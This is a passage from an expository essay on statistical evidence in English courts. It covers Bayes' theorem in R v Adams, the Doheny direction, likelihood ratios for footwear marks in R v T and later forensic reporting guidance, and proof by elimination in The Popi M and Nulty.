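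The other evidence favoured Adams. He was 37, and the woman put his age at 40 to 42 when she saw him. She did not pick him out at an identity parade, and she said in court that he did not look like her attacker. A former girlfriend testified that he had been with her that night. According to *Fundamentals of statistical evidence* (Aitken and Taroni, 2008), nobody challenged her evidence at the trial.

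The prosecution put the match probability, the chance that a random unrelated person would have the same profile, at 1 in 200 million. The defence replied that 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million might be more accurate. Adams also had a half-brother in his twenties whose DNA nobody had tested. A half-brother is much more likely to match than a stranger, and the prosecution's figure applied only to unrelated people.

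Adams's lawyers feared that the DNA figure would overwhelm the evidence in his favour, which had no numbers. *Probable cause?* (Balding, 1997) describes how they called the statistician Peter Donnelly to explain how Bayes' theorem combines the two kinds of evidence. Donnelly suggested probabilities that jurors might find reasonable for the alibi and the woman's evidence, and showed that with these values the case against Adams was only moderately strong. The prosecution did not object, and the judge told the jurors that they could use the theorem if they wished.

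### Working the sum

Aitken and Taroni give a set of illustrative figures. The prior odds are 1 to 200,000, which roughly reflects the number of local men who could have committed the crime. The probability that the woman would fail to identify Adams is 0.1 if he is guilty and 0.9 if he is innocent, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. The probability that his girlfriend would give him an alibi is 0.25 if he is guilty and 0.5 if he is innocent, a ratio of 1/2. A guilty man is certain to match, so a match probability of 1 in 20 million gives a likelihood ratio of 20 million. The calculation is then:

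odds of guilt = 1/200,000 × 20,000,000 × 1/9 × 1/2 ≈ 5.6

The result for each of the three match probabilities is:

| Match probability | Odds of guilt after the DNA match | After the woman's evidence | After the alibi | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 1,000 to 1 | 111 to 1 | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 100 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 10 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

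If proof beyond reasonable doubt means a probability of at least 95%, a juror who accepted these figures would convict on the prosecution's match probability and acquit on either of the defence's. The verdict changes at a match probability of about 1 in 68 million. On these figures, the verdict depended on which expert jurors believed about the DNA, and they could not use the theorem to decide that. Balding reports that the defence put the final odds as low as 3 to 1, or 75%.

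The prior matters just as much. Someone who thought 2 million men could have committed the crime would divide all the odds in the table by ten, which has the same effect as moving down one row.

The calculation rightly treats the woman's evidence as a single item, because her description, her failure to pick Adams out and her statement that he looked different all depend on the same memory of the same man. If she had misjudged her attacker's age, she would probably have made all three mistakes. A defence lawyer who gave each piece of evidence its own ratio of 1/9 would multiply the odds of guilt by 1/729 instead of 1/9. Even with the prosecution's match probability, Adams's probability of guilt would then fall from 98% to 41%. Using three ratios repeats the mistake of counting Ben's testimony in full when he has copied Anna's, except that here it would help the defendant.

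The match probability also covers only matches that occur by chance. As Aitken and Taroni point out, a laboratory can report a false match because of contamination, a testing error or misread results. Suppose this happens once in a million comparisons. An innocent man is then about 200 times more likely to match through a laboratory error than by chance, and the probability of guilt on the prosecution's figure falls from 98% to about 22%. The rarity of the profile would then hardly matter, as with the possible frame-up in Tribe's palm-print example.

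We can add the half-brother in a similar way. If he had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing the profile, and was otherwise as likely a suspect as any other local man, he alone would add as much doubt as the other 200,000 men together. On the prosecution's figure, the odds of guilt would halve to about 28 to 1, still a probability of 97%. Both error rates are invented, but working through them shows which gaps in the evidence were worth investigating.

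### Two appeals and a retrial

The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in April 1996 and ordered a retrial. It did so on the narrow ground that the trial judge had told jurors they could use Bayes' theorem but had not given them enough guidance on how to weigh the evidence without it.

The judges also said that nobody should have explained the theorem to the jury. In *Regina v Adams* (1996), Lord Justice Rose called it inappropriate to determine guilt by applying a formula to each piece of evidence, because jurors reach their verdicts through common sense and knowledge of the world. But neither side had disputed that the evidence was admissible, so the court had heard no argument about it. Lawyers call the judges' remarks obiter, meaning they were not needed for the decision and do not bind later courts.

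At the retrial that September, the defence again asked to explain Bayes' theorem, and this time the prosecution objected. The judge heard argument without the jury present, noted that the Court of Appeal's remarks were not binding, and allowed the evidence. Statisticians from both sides then drew up a questionnaire with pairs of questions, such as how likely the woman would be to say Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he was not. Jurors could write their answers in boxes and combine them with a formula, and the court gave them calculators. Donnelly himself doubted this was practical.

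The second jury also convicted. English juries do not give reasons, so nobody outside the jury room knows whether any juror filled in the form. The jurors could have used it and still convicted, since the illustrative figures and the prosecution's match probability give a 98% probability of guilt.

Adams appealed again. The court gave notice that it would hear argument on whether such evidence was admissible, and it dismissed the appeal in October 1997, in a judgment reported in 1998. Lord Chief Justice Bingham and two other judges called reliance on evidence of this kind "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". They ruled that experts should not encourage juries to put mathematical values on non-scientific evidence in cases like this one, which had no special features. LCCSA's *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997), a short summary for London criminal solicitors, describes the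 ruling as applying to "straightforward rape cases".

The ruling therefore did not forbid experts to give match probabilities or decide whether Bayes' theorem is correct, a question the first appeal had expressly left aside. But other courts have read the two judgments broadly. *Forensic Statistics and Justice* (2014) quotes an Australian appeal judge, Keith Mason, who said in 2001 that nobody could reduce the weighing of evidence to mathematical formulae, and that this was why courts had rejected Bayes' theorem "in this area".

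### Testing the judges' objections

Across the two appeals, the judges gave four reasons for keeping the theorem away from juries. They are not equally good.

One objection was that the method intruded on the jury's role. This applies better to the first trial, where an expert witness suggested how likely an alibi was to be false, than to the retrial, where jurors were given a questionnaire with blank boxes for their own estimates. The questionnaire still set out how to combine those estimates, but English judges often tell jurors how to reason. Under *R v Lucas* (1981), for example, judges tell jurors that a defendant's lie can support the prosecution's case only if it meets four conditions, because people also lie for reasons other than guilt. If a judge can explain that, it is hard to see why explaining how to combine two pieces of evidence must take the decision away from the jury.

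McNally and Lynch (2003), in *Science, "common sense" and DNA evidence*, argue that the court was restoring a boundary between scientific and common-sense evidence to protect the jury's role. But the verdict in *Adams* depended on weighing one against the other. If an expert may explain only the DNA evidence, the jurors get no help with that weighing, which is the hardest part of their task.

The objection about false precision is stronger. Rose said that turning the strength of evidence into a percentage was "entirely a matter of judgment" and that different jurors might choose different numbers even when they broadly agreed. Tribe had raised a similar worry, which applies well to *Adams* because nobody has data on how often girlfriends give false alibis. But Rose misdescribed the method. He spoke of giving each item of evidence a percentage probability of guilt, whereas Bayes' theorem needs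 the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. A juror who assigned probabilities the way Rose described would be likely to commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

Ranges can remove some of the false precision. Suppose a juror is sure only that the woman's evidence is between 3 and 30 times more probable if Adams is innocent, and that the alibi is between 1 and 4 times more probable. With the prosecution's match probability, Adams's probability of guilt lies between 89% and 99.7%. With 1 in 20 million it lies between 45% and 97%, and with 1 in 2 million between 8% and 77%. The juror could then see that on the weakest DNA figure no reasonable reading of the other evidence could justify a conviction, and that on the middle figure the verdict would depend on a guess.

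Aitken and Taroni defend using even somewhat arbitrary numbers because such numbers allow useful comparisons. Their argument is persuasive for an analyst who can try many values and discard the final figure, but a jury has to deliver a verdict and may find that figure hard to ignore. Dutch judges faced the same difficulty on a larger scale in the Breda Six case, where an expert tried to calculate a probability from all the evidence.

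Rose also asked how twelve jurors could combine their numbers. He thought they could only take an average, which would reflect nobody's view. This is a real problem because the answer depends on what they average. Suppose two jurors accept a match probability of 1 in 20 million and a ratio of 1/2 for the alibi. One gives the woman's evidence a ratio of 1/3 and gets a 94% probability of guilt, while the other gives it 1/30 and gets 63%. The average of their final probabilities is 78%, but if they average their ratios for the woman's evidence and then do the calculation, they get 90%.

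But jurors do not have to average their numbers. They must agree on a verdict, but can reach it for different reasons. Each could fill in the form separately, then compare answers and discuss why one juror trusted the woman's memory ten times as much as another did. Without numbers they would still disagree, but might not notice by how much.

The remaining objection is confusion, which the second appeal stressed most. The appeal judges thought confusion was possible among barristers, very probable among judges and almost certain among jurors. *Adams* gave this view some support, since a judge's incomplete explanation of the theorem had already led to one retrial. But neither judgment cited experiments on whether jurors would be less confused without any explanation.

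### The only number in the room

With the theorem excluded, jurors would still hear "1 in 200 million" from a scientist, but no number for the identification evidence or the alibi. The defence had called Donnelly because of this imbalance. Balding, writing while he believed the second appeal was still undecided, accepted that formulae might do jurors more harm than good. He added that few critics had an alternative for people who had to reason about probabilities without guidance. He thought the best outcome would be for lawyers and experts to learn the rules themselves and present evidence more carefully.

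The computer scientists Fenton and Neil (2000), in *The "Jury Observation Fallacy" and the use of Bayesian Networks*, proposed presenting probabilistic arguments to courts through Bayesian networks, so that software would do the calculations the second Adams jury had to do on calculators. In Queen Mary University of London's *The fallacy of reasoning about evidence in Court*, Fenton calls the legal system's failure to support Bayes' theorem "nothing short of scandalous". Software would remove mistakes in multiplication, but jurors would still have to decide how likely an innocent man was to have such an alibi. It would therefore address the objection about confusion better than the one about false precision.

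The argument that a lone number will dominate also depends on how people respond to such numbers. Teaching jurors Bayes' theorem should help a defendant like Adams if they give a DNA match more weight than it deserves, but it could help convict him if they give the match too little.

### How people read match statistics

In 1987 the psychologists William Thompson and Edward Schumann tested this with 144 American students in the role of jurors. The students read an account of a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched the robber's. Half read that there was a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. The others read that 2% of people had such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million. In the first group, 22% committed the prosecutor's fallacy and put the probability of guilt at 98%, compared with only 4% in the second. About one student in eight made the opposite mistake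 and treated the match as worthless, which was more common in the second group.

In a second experiment, 73 students read both mistaken arguments about a blood type found in 1% of people. About 29% thought the prosecutor's argument was correct, and about 69% accepted the defence's argument that the match was irrelevant because so many other people shared the blood type. In both experiments, the students generally gave the match less weight than Bayes' theorem implies.

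Aitken and Taroni found the same caution in people who knew more about trials. They showed DNA evidence to Scottish law students, forensic science students, practising lawyers and forensic scientists, and varied how they expressed its strength, for instance as the frequency of the profile or the percentage of the population it excluded. Every group gave a lower probability of guilt than Bayes' theorem implied. Wording again made a difference, as students of forensic science and forensic medicine were more willing to convict when they saw frequencies or percentages excluded than when they saw likelihood ratios or posterior odds.

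Many of these participants could not understand a likelihood ratio. They called it "very confusing", and some had "no idea" what it meant. If people with legal or scientific training struggle with the statement that results are 12,450 times more likely under one hypothesis than under another, the judges in *Adams* had good reason to doubt that jurors could multiply several such ratios together.

The experiments give less support to the defence's fear that the DNA figure would overwhelm everything else. But Thompson and Schumann used features shared by 1 or 2 people in 100, and a figure of 1 in 200 million may affect people differently. Their students worked alone, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case. They also had no teaching in Bayes' theorem, so we cannot tell from the results whether the retrial questionnaire would have helped. The clearest finding is that small changes in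 wording alter how people understand the same statistic, so courts have reason to choose the wording with care.

### The direction in R v Doheny and Adams

The Court of Appeal chose a wording in July 1996, between Denis Adams's first appeal and his retrial, in a case about two other men, Alan Doheny and Gary Adams. At Doheny's trial, an expert calculated that the chance of finding his combination of DNA and blood groups was about 1 in 40 million. Counsel then asked for the likelihood of "it being anybody other than Alan Doheny". The expert gave the same figure, then agreed that he was sure it was Doheny. Aitken, Roberts and Jackson reproduce the exchange in *Fundamentals of Probability and Statistical Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*.

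This was the prosecutor's fallacy. The Court of Appeal had quashed Andrew Deen's rape conviction in 1993 after an expert made the same mistake with a figure of 1 in 3 million. More than a decade later, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found that an accredited forensic laboratory still routinely made it in written reports.

In *Regina v Doheny, Adams* (1996), the court told experts to state how often the DNA profile occurs and, if they had the data, how many people in Britain or in a smaller relevant group would share it. They should not say how likely it was that the defendant left the stain. The court suggested that judges then tell the jury something like this: the scientific evidence indicates that probably only four or five men in the area could have left the stain, and the defendant is one of them. The jury must decide on all the evidence whether it is sure that he left it, or whether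 one of the others might have.

Lord Justice Phillips illustrated the reasoning with a DNA profile shared by 26 men in the United Kingdom. If a suspect has a convincing alibi at the other end of England, he is probably not the culprit despite the match. If other evidence places him near the scene, the match becomes very strong evidence, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence for two of the 26 to have been there. This reasoning is Bayesian but doesn't use the formula, and the judges who recommended it also endorsed the remarks in Denis Adams's first appeal about keeping Bayes' theorem out of criminal trials.

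The experiment with the hair match suggests the direction makes the prosecutor's fallacy less likely, because it reminds jurors of the other people with the same profile. But the direction does not explain how to combine the match with evidence that points the other way, which was the problem in Denis Adams's case.

Counting could also have helped with that. Imagine 1,000 towns like the one where the woman was attacked, each with one guilty man and 200,000 innocent ones. With a match probability of 1 in 20 million, all 1,000 guilty men match, and so do about 10 innocent men. On the illustrative figures, a guilty man has a 2.5% chance of both escaping identification and having an alibi, which leaves 25 guilty men. An innocent man has a 45% chance of both, which leaves 4.5 innocent men. The odds of guilt are 25 to 4.5, or about 5.6 to 1, the same as before. Jurors would still have to guess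 the percentages, but they could follow each step without knowing Bayes' theorem.

Aitken and Taroni found two faults in the direction itself. Suppose that the match probability is 1 in 1,000 and the relevant population is 1,000. The defendant matches, and about one of the other 999 people would be expected to match by chance, so the probability that the defendant left the stain is only about 50%. But a judge following *Doheny* would tell the jury that probably only one person could have left the stain, which sounds conclusive.

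The direction also breaks down when profiles are extremely rare. With a match probability of 1 in a billion, the judge would have to say that the defendant was one of about six people in the world. The direction would have been awkward even in Denis Adams's case, because the judge could not have told the jury how many other men might match without first choosing between the experts. The United Kingdom had nearly 30 million men and boys, so the defence's figures implied either about 15 other matches or only one or two, while the prosecution's implied that there was probably no other match.

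Later defendants argued that *Doheny* required experts to have statistics before giving an opinion about DNA. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in a 2013 judgment published by The National Archives. It held that an expert may sometimes tell a jury how significant a DNA finding is even without a reliable match probability. The court relied partly on *R v T*, a 2010 case in which the judges had applied the objections from *Adams* to a shoe print.

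## R v T: a likelihood ratio built on thin data

On 4 July 2006 somebody shot a man dead at an address in Manchester. Police found shoe marks there, and about 15 weeks later they recovered a pair of Nike trainers from a suspect whom the courts call T. An examiner from the Forensic Science Service (FSS), then a government-owned company, told the jury there was "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that T's trainers had made the marks. The jury convicted T of murder.

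In October 2010 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. The examiner had calculated a likelihood ratio from data the judges considered inadequate, and he never mentioned the ratio. The judges also said that experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and perhaps a few other fields with good statistics. Many forensic scientists protested, and later guidance has mostly supported their position.

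### From four features to one phrase

The examiner, a Mr Ryder, compared the pattern of the soles, their size, their wear and their damage. For each feature he estimated how probable the findings were if T's trainers had made the marks, and how probable they were if another pair had. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, describe the calculation, which comes to this:

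| Feature | Probability if T's trainers made the marks | Probability if another pair did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole pattern | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Size | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Wear | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Damage | 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The figure for the pattern came from the FSS's own records, in which 20% of the shoes its laboratories examined between 2005 and 2007 had this sole. Only about 3% of the trainers were size 11, like T's, which would have given a ratio of 33. But a mark doesn't show the exact size of a shoe, so Ryder used a more cautious 10%, as the forensic statistician James Curran (2011) explains in *The use of Bayes' Theorem in jeopardy in the United Kingdom?* The figures for wear and damage were Ryder's own judgement. He thought wear ruled out half of the trainers with this pattern and size, and damage hardly any more.

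Multiplying the ratios was reasonable here, unlike in *Collins*. Ryder estimated how common the wear was among trainers that already had the right pattern and size, so his figure allowed for any connection between those features.

He then looked up the result on a scale the FSS used to turn ratios into words. A ratio between 1 and 10 was "weak or limited" support, 10 to 100 was "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "moderately strong", and 1,000 to 10,000 "strong". Ratios up to a million were "very strong", and anything higher was "extremely strong".

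A phrase on this scale covers a wide range of ratios. Ratios of 10 and 100 both count as "moderate" support, but if the other evidence puts the odds that T's trainers made the marks at 1 to 100, a ratio of 10 raises the probability to about 9% and a ratio of 100 raises it to 50%. Ryder's ratio was also on the boundary between two phrases. If he had estimated that 40% of the trainers would show similar wear, instead of 50%, the ratio would have been 125 and he could have told the jury that the support was "moderately strong".

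The weakest step was the evaluation of damage. *A Bayesian network approach to evaluating footwear evidence*, which uses the case to test a model, reports that the marks showed damage missing from T's soles, and the soles had damage missing from the marks. Ryder explained both differences by the 15 weeks between the killing and the recovery of the shoes. That is possible, but a mismatch is still more probable if the marks came from another pair. The Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom* therefore argues that the ratio for damage should have been below 1. If there was an even chance that 15 weeks of walking would remove or disguise all the matching damage, that ratio would be about 0.5 and the total would fall to 50, which is still "moderate" support. If the chance was 1 in 20, the total would be 5 and the support "weak or limited".

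### Which shoes to count

At the trial Ryder gave different figures when defence counsel cross-examined him. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole between 1996 and 2006, while British shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. The periods do not match, but a rough division suggests that only 1 pair in 380 had the pattern, compared with 1 in 5 in the FSS records. Replacing one source with the other makes the evidence look about 76 times stronger:

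| Source for the pattern | Share of shoes assumed to be the right size | Likelihood ratio | Phrase on the FSS scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSS records | 10% | 100 | Moderate, at the upper limit |
| FSS records | 3% | about 330 | Moderately strong |
| National sales | 10% | about 7,600 | Strong |
| National sales | 3% | about 25,000 | Very strong |

With the same prior odds of 1 to 100, the probability that T's trainers made the marks is 50% in the first row and more than 99% in the last.

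The Court of Appeal distrusted both sources. The sales figures left out counterfeits and shoes sold by Foot Locker. The FSS database contained only 8,122 shoes, while British shops sold about 42 million pairs a year. The judges said the database represented 0.00006% of annual sales, but 8,122 is about 0.02% of 42 million.

Either way, the percentage matters little. As the legal scholar David Kaye (2012) points out in *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part III)*, the accuracy of a large random sample depends on how many items it contains and hardly at all on the size of the population. If the 8,122 shoes were a random sample, the usual margin of error around 20% would be less than one percentage point, and the ratio for the pattern would be between about 4.8 and 5.2.

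The main difficulty is deciding whose shoes the sample should represent. Many people who buy trainers in Britain would never be at a crime scene, and Redmayne and colleagues note that university lecturers and teenage boys presumably buy different ones. The FSS records covered far fewer shoes, but those shoes belonged to people suspected of crimes. If T's trainers did not make the marks, those of somebody in a similar position probably did, so the FSS records, which were much more favourable to T, may have been the better comparison.

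But neither source showed how common these trainers were in that part of Manchester in the summer of 2006. The judges noted that a shop's discount or a local fashion could make a shoe common in one area, and that nobody had measured such effects. The missing data is a good reason to distrust a precise ratio, but a weaker reason to reject "moderate support". Even if half of the possible culprits wore this pattern and a fifth of those pairs were the right size, Ryder's ratio would be 20, still within the "moderate" range. Redmayne and colleagues point out that data can be good enough for a cautious conclusion but too poor for a bold one. They think the court should have asked whether the records supported the phrase Ryder used.

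### The missing calculation

The jury heard none of Ryder's ratios. His written reports also omitted them, along with the scale from which he took the word "moderate". After the trial, the defence asked Allan Jamieson of the Forensic Institute, a private consultancy, to review the scientific evidence. The Forensic Institute's *Commentary on the case of R v T on footwear mark evidence* (2011) reports that Jamieson found the formula on one of Ryder's working papers, beside the words "mod evidence".

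Ryder said he had reached his opinion through experience and used the formula to confirm it. The judges accepted this and did not blame him for following FSS practice. But they held that it was "simply wrong in principle" for an expert's report to leave out how he reached his conclusion. Defence counsel could have used the calculation to challenge him, and the trial might have ended differently.

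The omission also left the jurors with inconsistent evidence. The word "moderate" was based on the FSS records, but the numbers they heard, which the trial judge repeated in his summing-up, came from national sales. A juror who did the division would have found that only about 1 pair of sports shoes in 13,000 had the right pattern and size. That makes the evidence look far stronger than Ryder's own calculation did, and nobody else in court could explain the difference because only he knew about the calculation.

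The weak data and the missing calculation need different remedies, though people often treat them as one complaint. Even with a perfect database, the calculation should have been in the report. Disclosing it would not have shown how common the trainers were in Manchester, but it would have let the defence ask. Readers of AI companies' risk reports face the same obstacle when the companies withhold the evidence behind a conclusion.

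Ryder had written his figures down, so Jamieson could check them, and critics could later see that Ryder had given the mismatched damage no weight. An examiner who relied on experience alone might have made the same mistake without leaving a record of it. The judges heard that some FSS examiners worked that way, with little regard to databases.

### Doing without ratios

The judges said more broadly that experts should not use likelihood ratios "outside the field of DNA", except perhaps where there was a similarly firm statistical base. Strictly, the decision binds later courts only on footwear evidence. The judges cited the second appeal in *R v Adams* in support, but that ruling concerned jurors who applied Bayes' theorem to non-scientific evidence. It did not consider how experts should assess their own findings.

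Ryder had not applied Bayes' theorem either. Kaye's *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part II)* (2012) explains that Ryder never gave prior odds or a probability that T's trainers had made the marks. He described only the strength of the footwear evidence and left those judgements to the jury.

The court preferred experts to say that a shoe "could have made" a mark, a phrase it called more precise than "moderate support". An examiner could give a stronger opinion if the size or pattern was unusual, but should present it as a personal opinion based on experience, without using a formula or the word "scientific".

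"Could have made" is much less precise. Redmayne and colleagues point out that it is compatible with any other shoe having made the mark, just as a witness who says the culprit had two legs has said very little about who it was. The phrase can also mislead, because jurors may assume that the prosecution would not mention a possibility unless it was important. Police found a particle of firearm residue in the pocket of Barry George, whom a jury later convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. The finding turned out to be equally probable whether or not he had fired the gun, so its likelihood ratio was 1. An expert could truthfully have said that the particle "could have come" from the murder weapon, even though it was no evidence of his guilt.

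Relying on experience does not avoid statistics either. The Court of Appeal decided *South, R. v* (2011) five months after *R v T*. At trial, a footwear examiner had told the jury that there was "moderately strong" support for a match between a burglar's shoe marks and the defendant's trainers. He had worked in the field since 1982 and saw that type of shoe in only 2% of his cases. The judges held that his evidence complied with *R v T*. They therefore accepted a frequency from one man's casework, although the same court had rejected one from a database of 8,122 shoes in that earlier case.

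Defence counsel in *South* also told the judges that, under cross-examination, this examiner had apparently said his phrase meant a probability well above 50% that the defendant's shoes had made the marks. This is the prosecutor's fallacy. "Moderately strong" meant a ratio of at most 1,000 on the FSS scale, and with prior odds of 1 to 10,000, even a ratio of 1,000 gives a probability of only about 9%. Replacing numbers with words had not prevented the mistake, and the judges did not comment on it.

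### The forensic scientists' reply

Many forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a statement defending likelihood ratios, and Berger, Buckleton and colleagues (2011) expanded on it in *Evidence evaluation*. They feared that courts would apply the ruling to every forensic discipline. They argued that any sample is incomplete and that scientists always have to judge how relevant it is, even with DNA. Kaye agreed that judgement is unavoidable but thought they had gone too far in calling the resulting probabilities personal. A frequency counted in a database is still different from a guess, even if somebody had to choose the database.

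Morrison (2012) writes in *The likelihood-ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* that a likelihood ratio is also a way of reasoning that does not require a database. An expert must ask how probable the findings are under each side's account, whether the answer comes from 8,000 records or from memory. *How to assign a likelihood ratio in a footwear mark case* (2012) adds that an expert may need only a relative value. Someone who cannot say how often a particular pattern of wear occurs may still be able to say it is several times more probable under one account than the other.

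This reply is right about the logic. An examiner who calls a match strong evidence must believe that the match would be less probable if another shoe had made the mark, and refusing to estimate how much less probable makes the opinion harder to check. But the reply does not show that an examiner's estimates are accurate. Jamieson complained that nobody had established how reliably examiners could link marks to shoes recovered months later. Morrison also wanted representative data wherever possible, and tests of the whole method under conditions like those in the case.

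Tests in other forensic fields suggest that verbal scales may overstate the strength of evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* found that the measured likelihood ratios were modest compared with the phrases on published scales. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* reports that the verbal scale used by firearms examiners may also overstate their evidence.

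Redmayne and colleagues proposed reading *R v T* constructively, as an objection to unreliable data and undisclosed reasoning rather than a general ban on likelihood ratios. The Forensic Institute, whose director had helped T's defence, read it similarly. It quoted the judges' statement that with reliable data a court would have to consider how experts should use likelihood ratios and explain them to a jury. This reading makes better sense of the judgment as a whole, but Redmayne and colleagues admitted that some passages do not fit it. They worried that experts who took those passages literally would keep using ratios privately but omit them from their reports, which was the practice the court had condemned.

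### What experts have to report now

In *Dlugosz, R. v* (2013), the Court of Appeal ruled that experts may sometimes assess DNA evidence without a match probability, but it required more disclosure when they do. The expert's report must describe in detail the experience behind the opinion, and the jury must be told that the opinion has no statistical basis. The judges allowed these opinions despite a study in which 17 DNA scientists examined the same mixed sample and reached varying conclusions.

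European forensic institutes took a different approach from *R v T*. Their network, ENFSI, published a guideline for evaluative reporting in 2015 that bases the evaluation of findings on a likelihood ratio in every forensic discipline. The ratio can draw on the expert's knowledge as well as on data.

In England and Wales, a statutory code now governs forensic work. Its second version took effect in October 2025 and requires experts to identify the data behind an evaluative opinion and set out any statistical models and assumptions. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance published that January, explains how to report the opinion. It prefers a numerical likelihood ratio where the data are good enough, and otherwise makes the form of the answer depend on the evidence behind it:

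| Basis for the probabilities | How the expert should report the ratio |
|---|---|
| A relevant, good-quality data set of sufficient size | As a number, to one or two significant figures |
| Limited data that another expert can inspect | As a range such as "between ten and one hundred times", with a phrase |
| Experience alone | In words, with a warning that other experts may disagree |
| A mixture of these | In the way that suits the least precise of them |

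Ryder's calculation would fall into the last row. He took his figure for the pattern from a database but based his figure for wear on experience, so he would now have to report the result in words. He would also have to explain where each estimate came from and include the full verbal scale. If the defence disputed his figure for the pattern, its expert should be able to inspect the FSS records. The judges in *R v T* had complained that those records belonged to the FSS and were not routinely available to other examiners.

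The new scale describes how probable the findings are instead of how much "support" they give. The findings are "slightly more probable" under one account than the other for ratios of about 3 to 10, "more probable" for 10 to 100, "much more probable" for 100 to 1,000, and "very much more probable" for 1,000 to 10,000. The guidance also recommends a standard warning that this does not imply that one account is more likely to be true than the other. A similar warning might have corrected the examiner in *South*.

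Experts who have only experience to rely on must use the same phrases, although the guidance forbids anyone to work back from a phrase to a number. That ban may be hard to enforce, because the published scale gives a range of numbers beside every phrase, and a juror who sees it can easily read across. The Court of Appeal had foreseen the problem in *R v Atkins* (2009). It allowed an expert in facial comparison to use a scale of phrases but preferred the phrases to have no numbers, in case jurors mistook the numbers for measurements.

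It is unclear how much the choice between words and numbers affects jurors. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, describes an experiment by Bali and Martire in which the choice made no significant difference to people who read an entire expert report. Earlier studies, which showed people only extracts, had found a difference. The guidance therefore also aims to improve the opinions themselves. It tells experts to have their judgement tested regularly on samples whose source the organisers know, if possible without the experts realising that they are being tested.

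The regulator cannot overrule the Court of Appeal, so lawyers can still cite *R v T* against a footwear examiner who gives the jury a numerical likelihood ratio. But the 2026 guidance lists collections of sole patterns among the data that experts may use to calculate such a ratio.

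## The Popi M, Nulty and Re A: proof by ruling out the alternatives

Another way to prove a claim is to rule out every other explanation. English civil courts examined this kind of argument in cases about a sunken ship, a fire and the death of a child. They had good reasons to distrust it. In 2013 the Court of Appeal added a much weaker objection, that nobody can properly put a percentage on the chance that something has happened.

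### The ship and the submarine

The *Popi M* sank in calm seas and fair weather after water burst through the hull into the engine room. The owners claimed on their insurance and had to prove that a cause covered by the policy had sunk the ship. They mainly suggested that it had hit a submerged submarine. The insurers replied that wear and tear had made the ship unfit for sea. Lord Justice Toulson recounted in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013) that each side recognised its own theory was highly improbable, and defended it only because the other side's seemed almost impossible.

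The trial judge, Mr Justice Bingham, effectively ruled out the insurers' account of the wear and tear. That left either the submarine or some form of wear and tear that nobody could describe. He had disbelieved the submarine theory throughout the trial, but he accepted it on the balance of probabilities because he had to decide the case on the evidence.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, reversed Bingham's decision in 1985. Lord Brandon compared Bingham's reasoning to Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after you eliminate the impossible must be the truth. He gave three reasons why judges should not follow that rule.

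The most important reason was that a judge does not have to choose between the explanations on offer. If the evidence is too poor, the judge can find that the party with the burden of proof has not proved its case. Lord Brandon said that no judge likes deciding a case this way, but sometimes it is the only just course. The owners had the burden, so they should have lost even though nobody knew why the ship sank. Finding that they had not proved their case does not mean finding that there was no submarine.

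His second reason was that elimination works only if the judge knows all the relevant facts and can rule out every other explanation. The *Popi M* lay too deep for a diver to examine the hole, and an examination might have shown what made it.

Some invented figures show how much an unknown cause matters. Suppose that in ten million similar voyages, 10 ships sink after hitting a submarine, 1 sinks from the wear the insurers described, and 20 sink from unidentified defects. If we consider only the two named causes, the probability that a submarine sank the ship is 10 in 11, or 91%. Including the unidentified defects reduces it to 10 in 31, or 32%. Ruling out the insurers' theory would then raise it only to 33%. A submarine collision would be more likely than not only if it were more probable than all the other causes together, including those nobody had thought of.

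Lord Brandon's third reason was that it defies common sense to call an event extremely improbable and then find that it probably happened. Two commenters on *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)*, a post on the Cambridge statistics website Understanding Uncertainty, thought this confused the probability before the evidence with the probability after it. Any particular cause of a sinking is improbable before a ship sets out, but once the ship has sunk, one of them must have happened. One commenter compared this to Sally Clark's case, where two cot deaths and two murders were both very rare, but the babies had died. If Lord Brandon meant that the submarine explanation was still improbable after all the evidence, he was right, but he was only restating the standard of proof.

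### The cigarette and the cable

On 2 April 2005 a fire broke out at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes, where an electrical engineer named Michael Nulty had been working alone. The council sued him for negligence, and after he died his insurer defended the claim. The parties agreed that the fire had only three possible causes: a discarded cigarette, an electrical arc from a live cable, or arson by an intruder.

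The trial judge, Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart, ruled out the intruder and thought the cable only a remote possibility. The coil of cable was left over from a machine removed nine years earlier and, unknown to anyone, was still live. It had arcing damage, but the fire could have caused that. For the cable to have started the fire, a rat would have had to gnaw through its hard insulation, somebody would then have had to move the bare section against metal during a power cut that day, and the cable would have had to stay live for over half an hour after the power returned.

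The cigarette also seemed unlikely. Nulty had nearly 30 years' experience, had trained as a firefighter, and insisted he would never have smoked in a building full of waste paper. But Edwards-Stuart held that if the other possible causes were very much less likely, the cigarette became "in law" the probable cause. The insurer appealed, arguing that this contradicted *The Popi M*.

The Court of Appeal rejected his rule but upheld his decision. In paragraph 34 of the judgment, Toulson wrote that a court must look at the whole picture, including gaps in the evidence and other possible explanations. Working through a list of possibilities can end with only the "least unlikely cause of loss". The court must therefore finish by asking whether the evidence as a whole makes the suggested explanation more probable than not. Eliminating the alternatives may well persuade the court, but no rule of law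 requires it to be persuaded.

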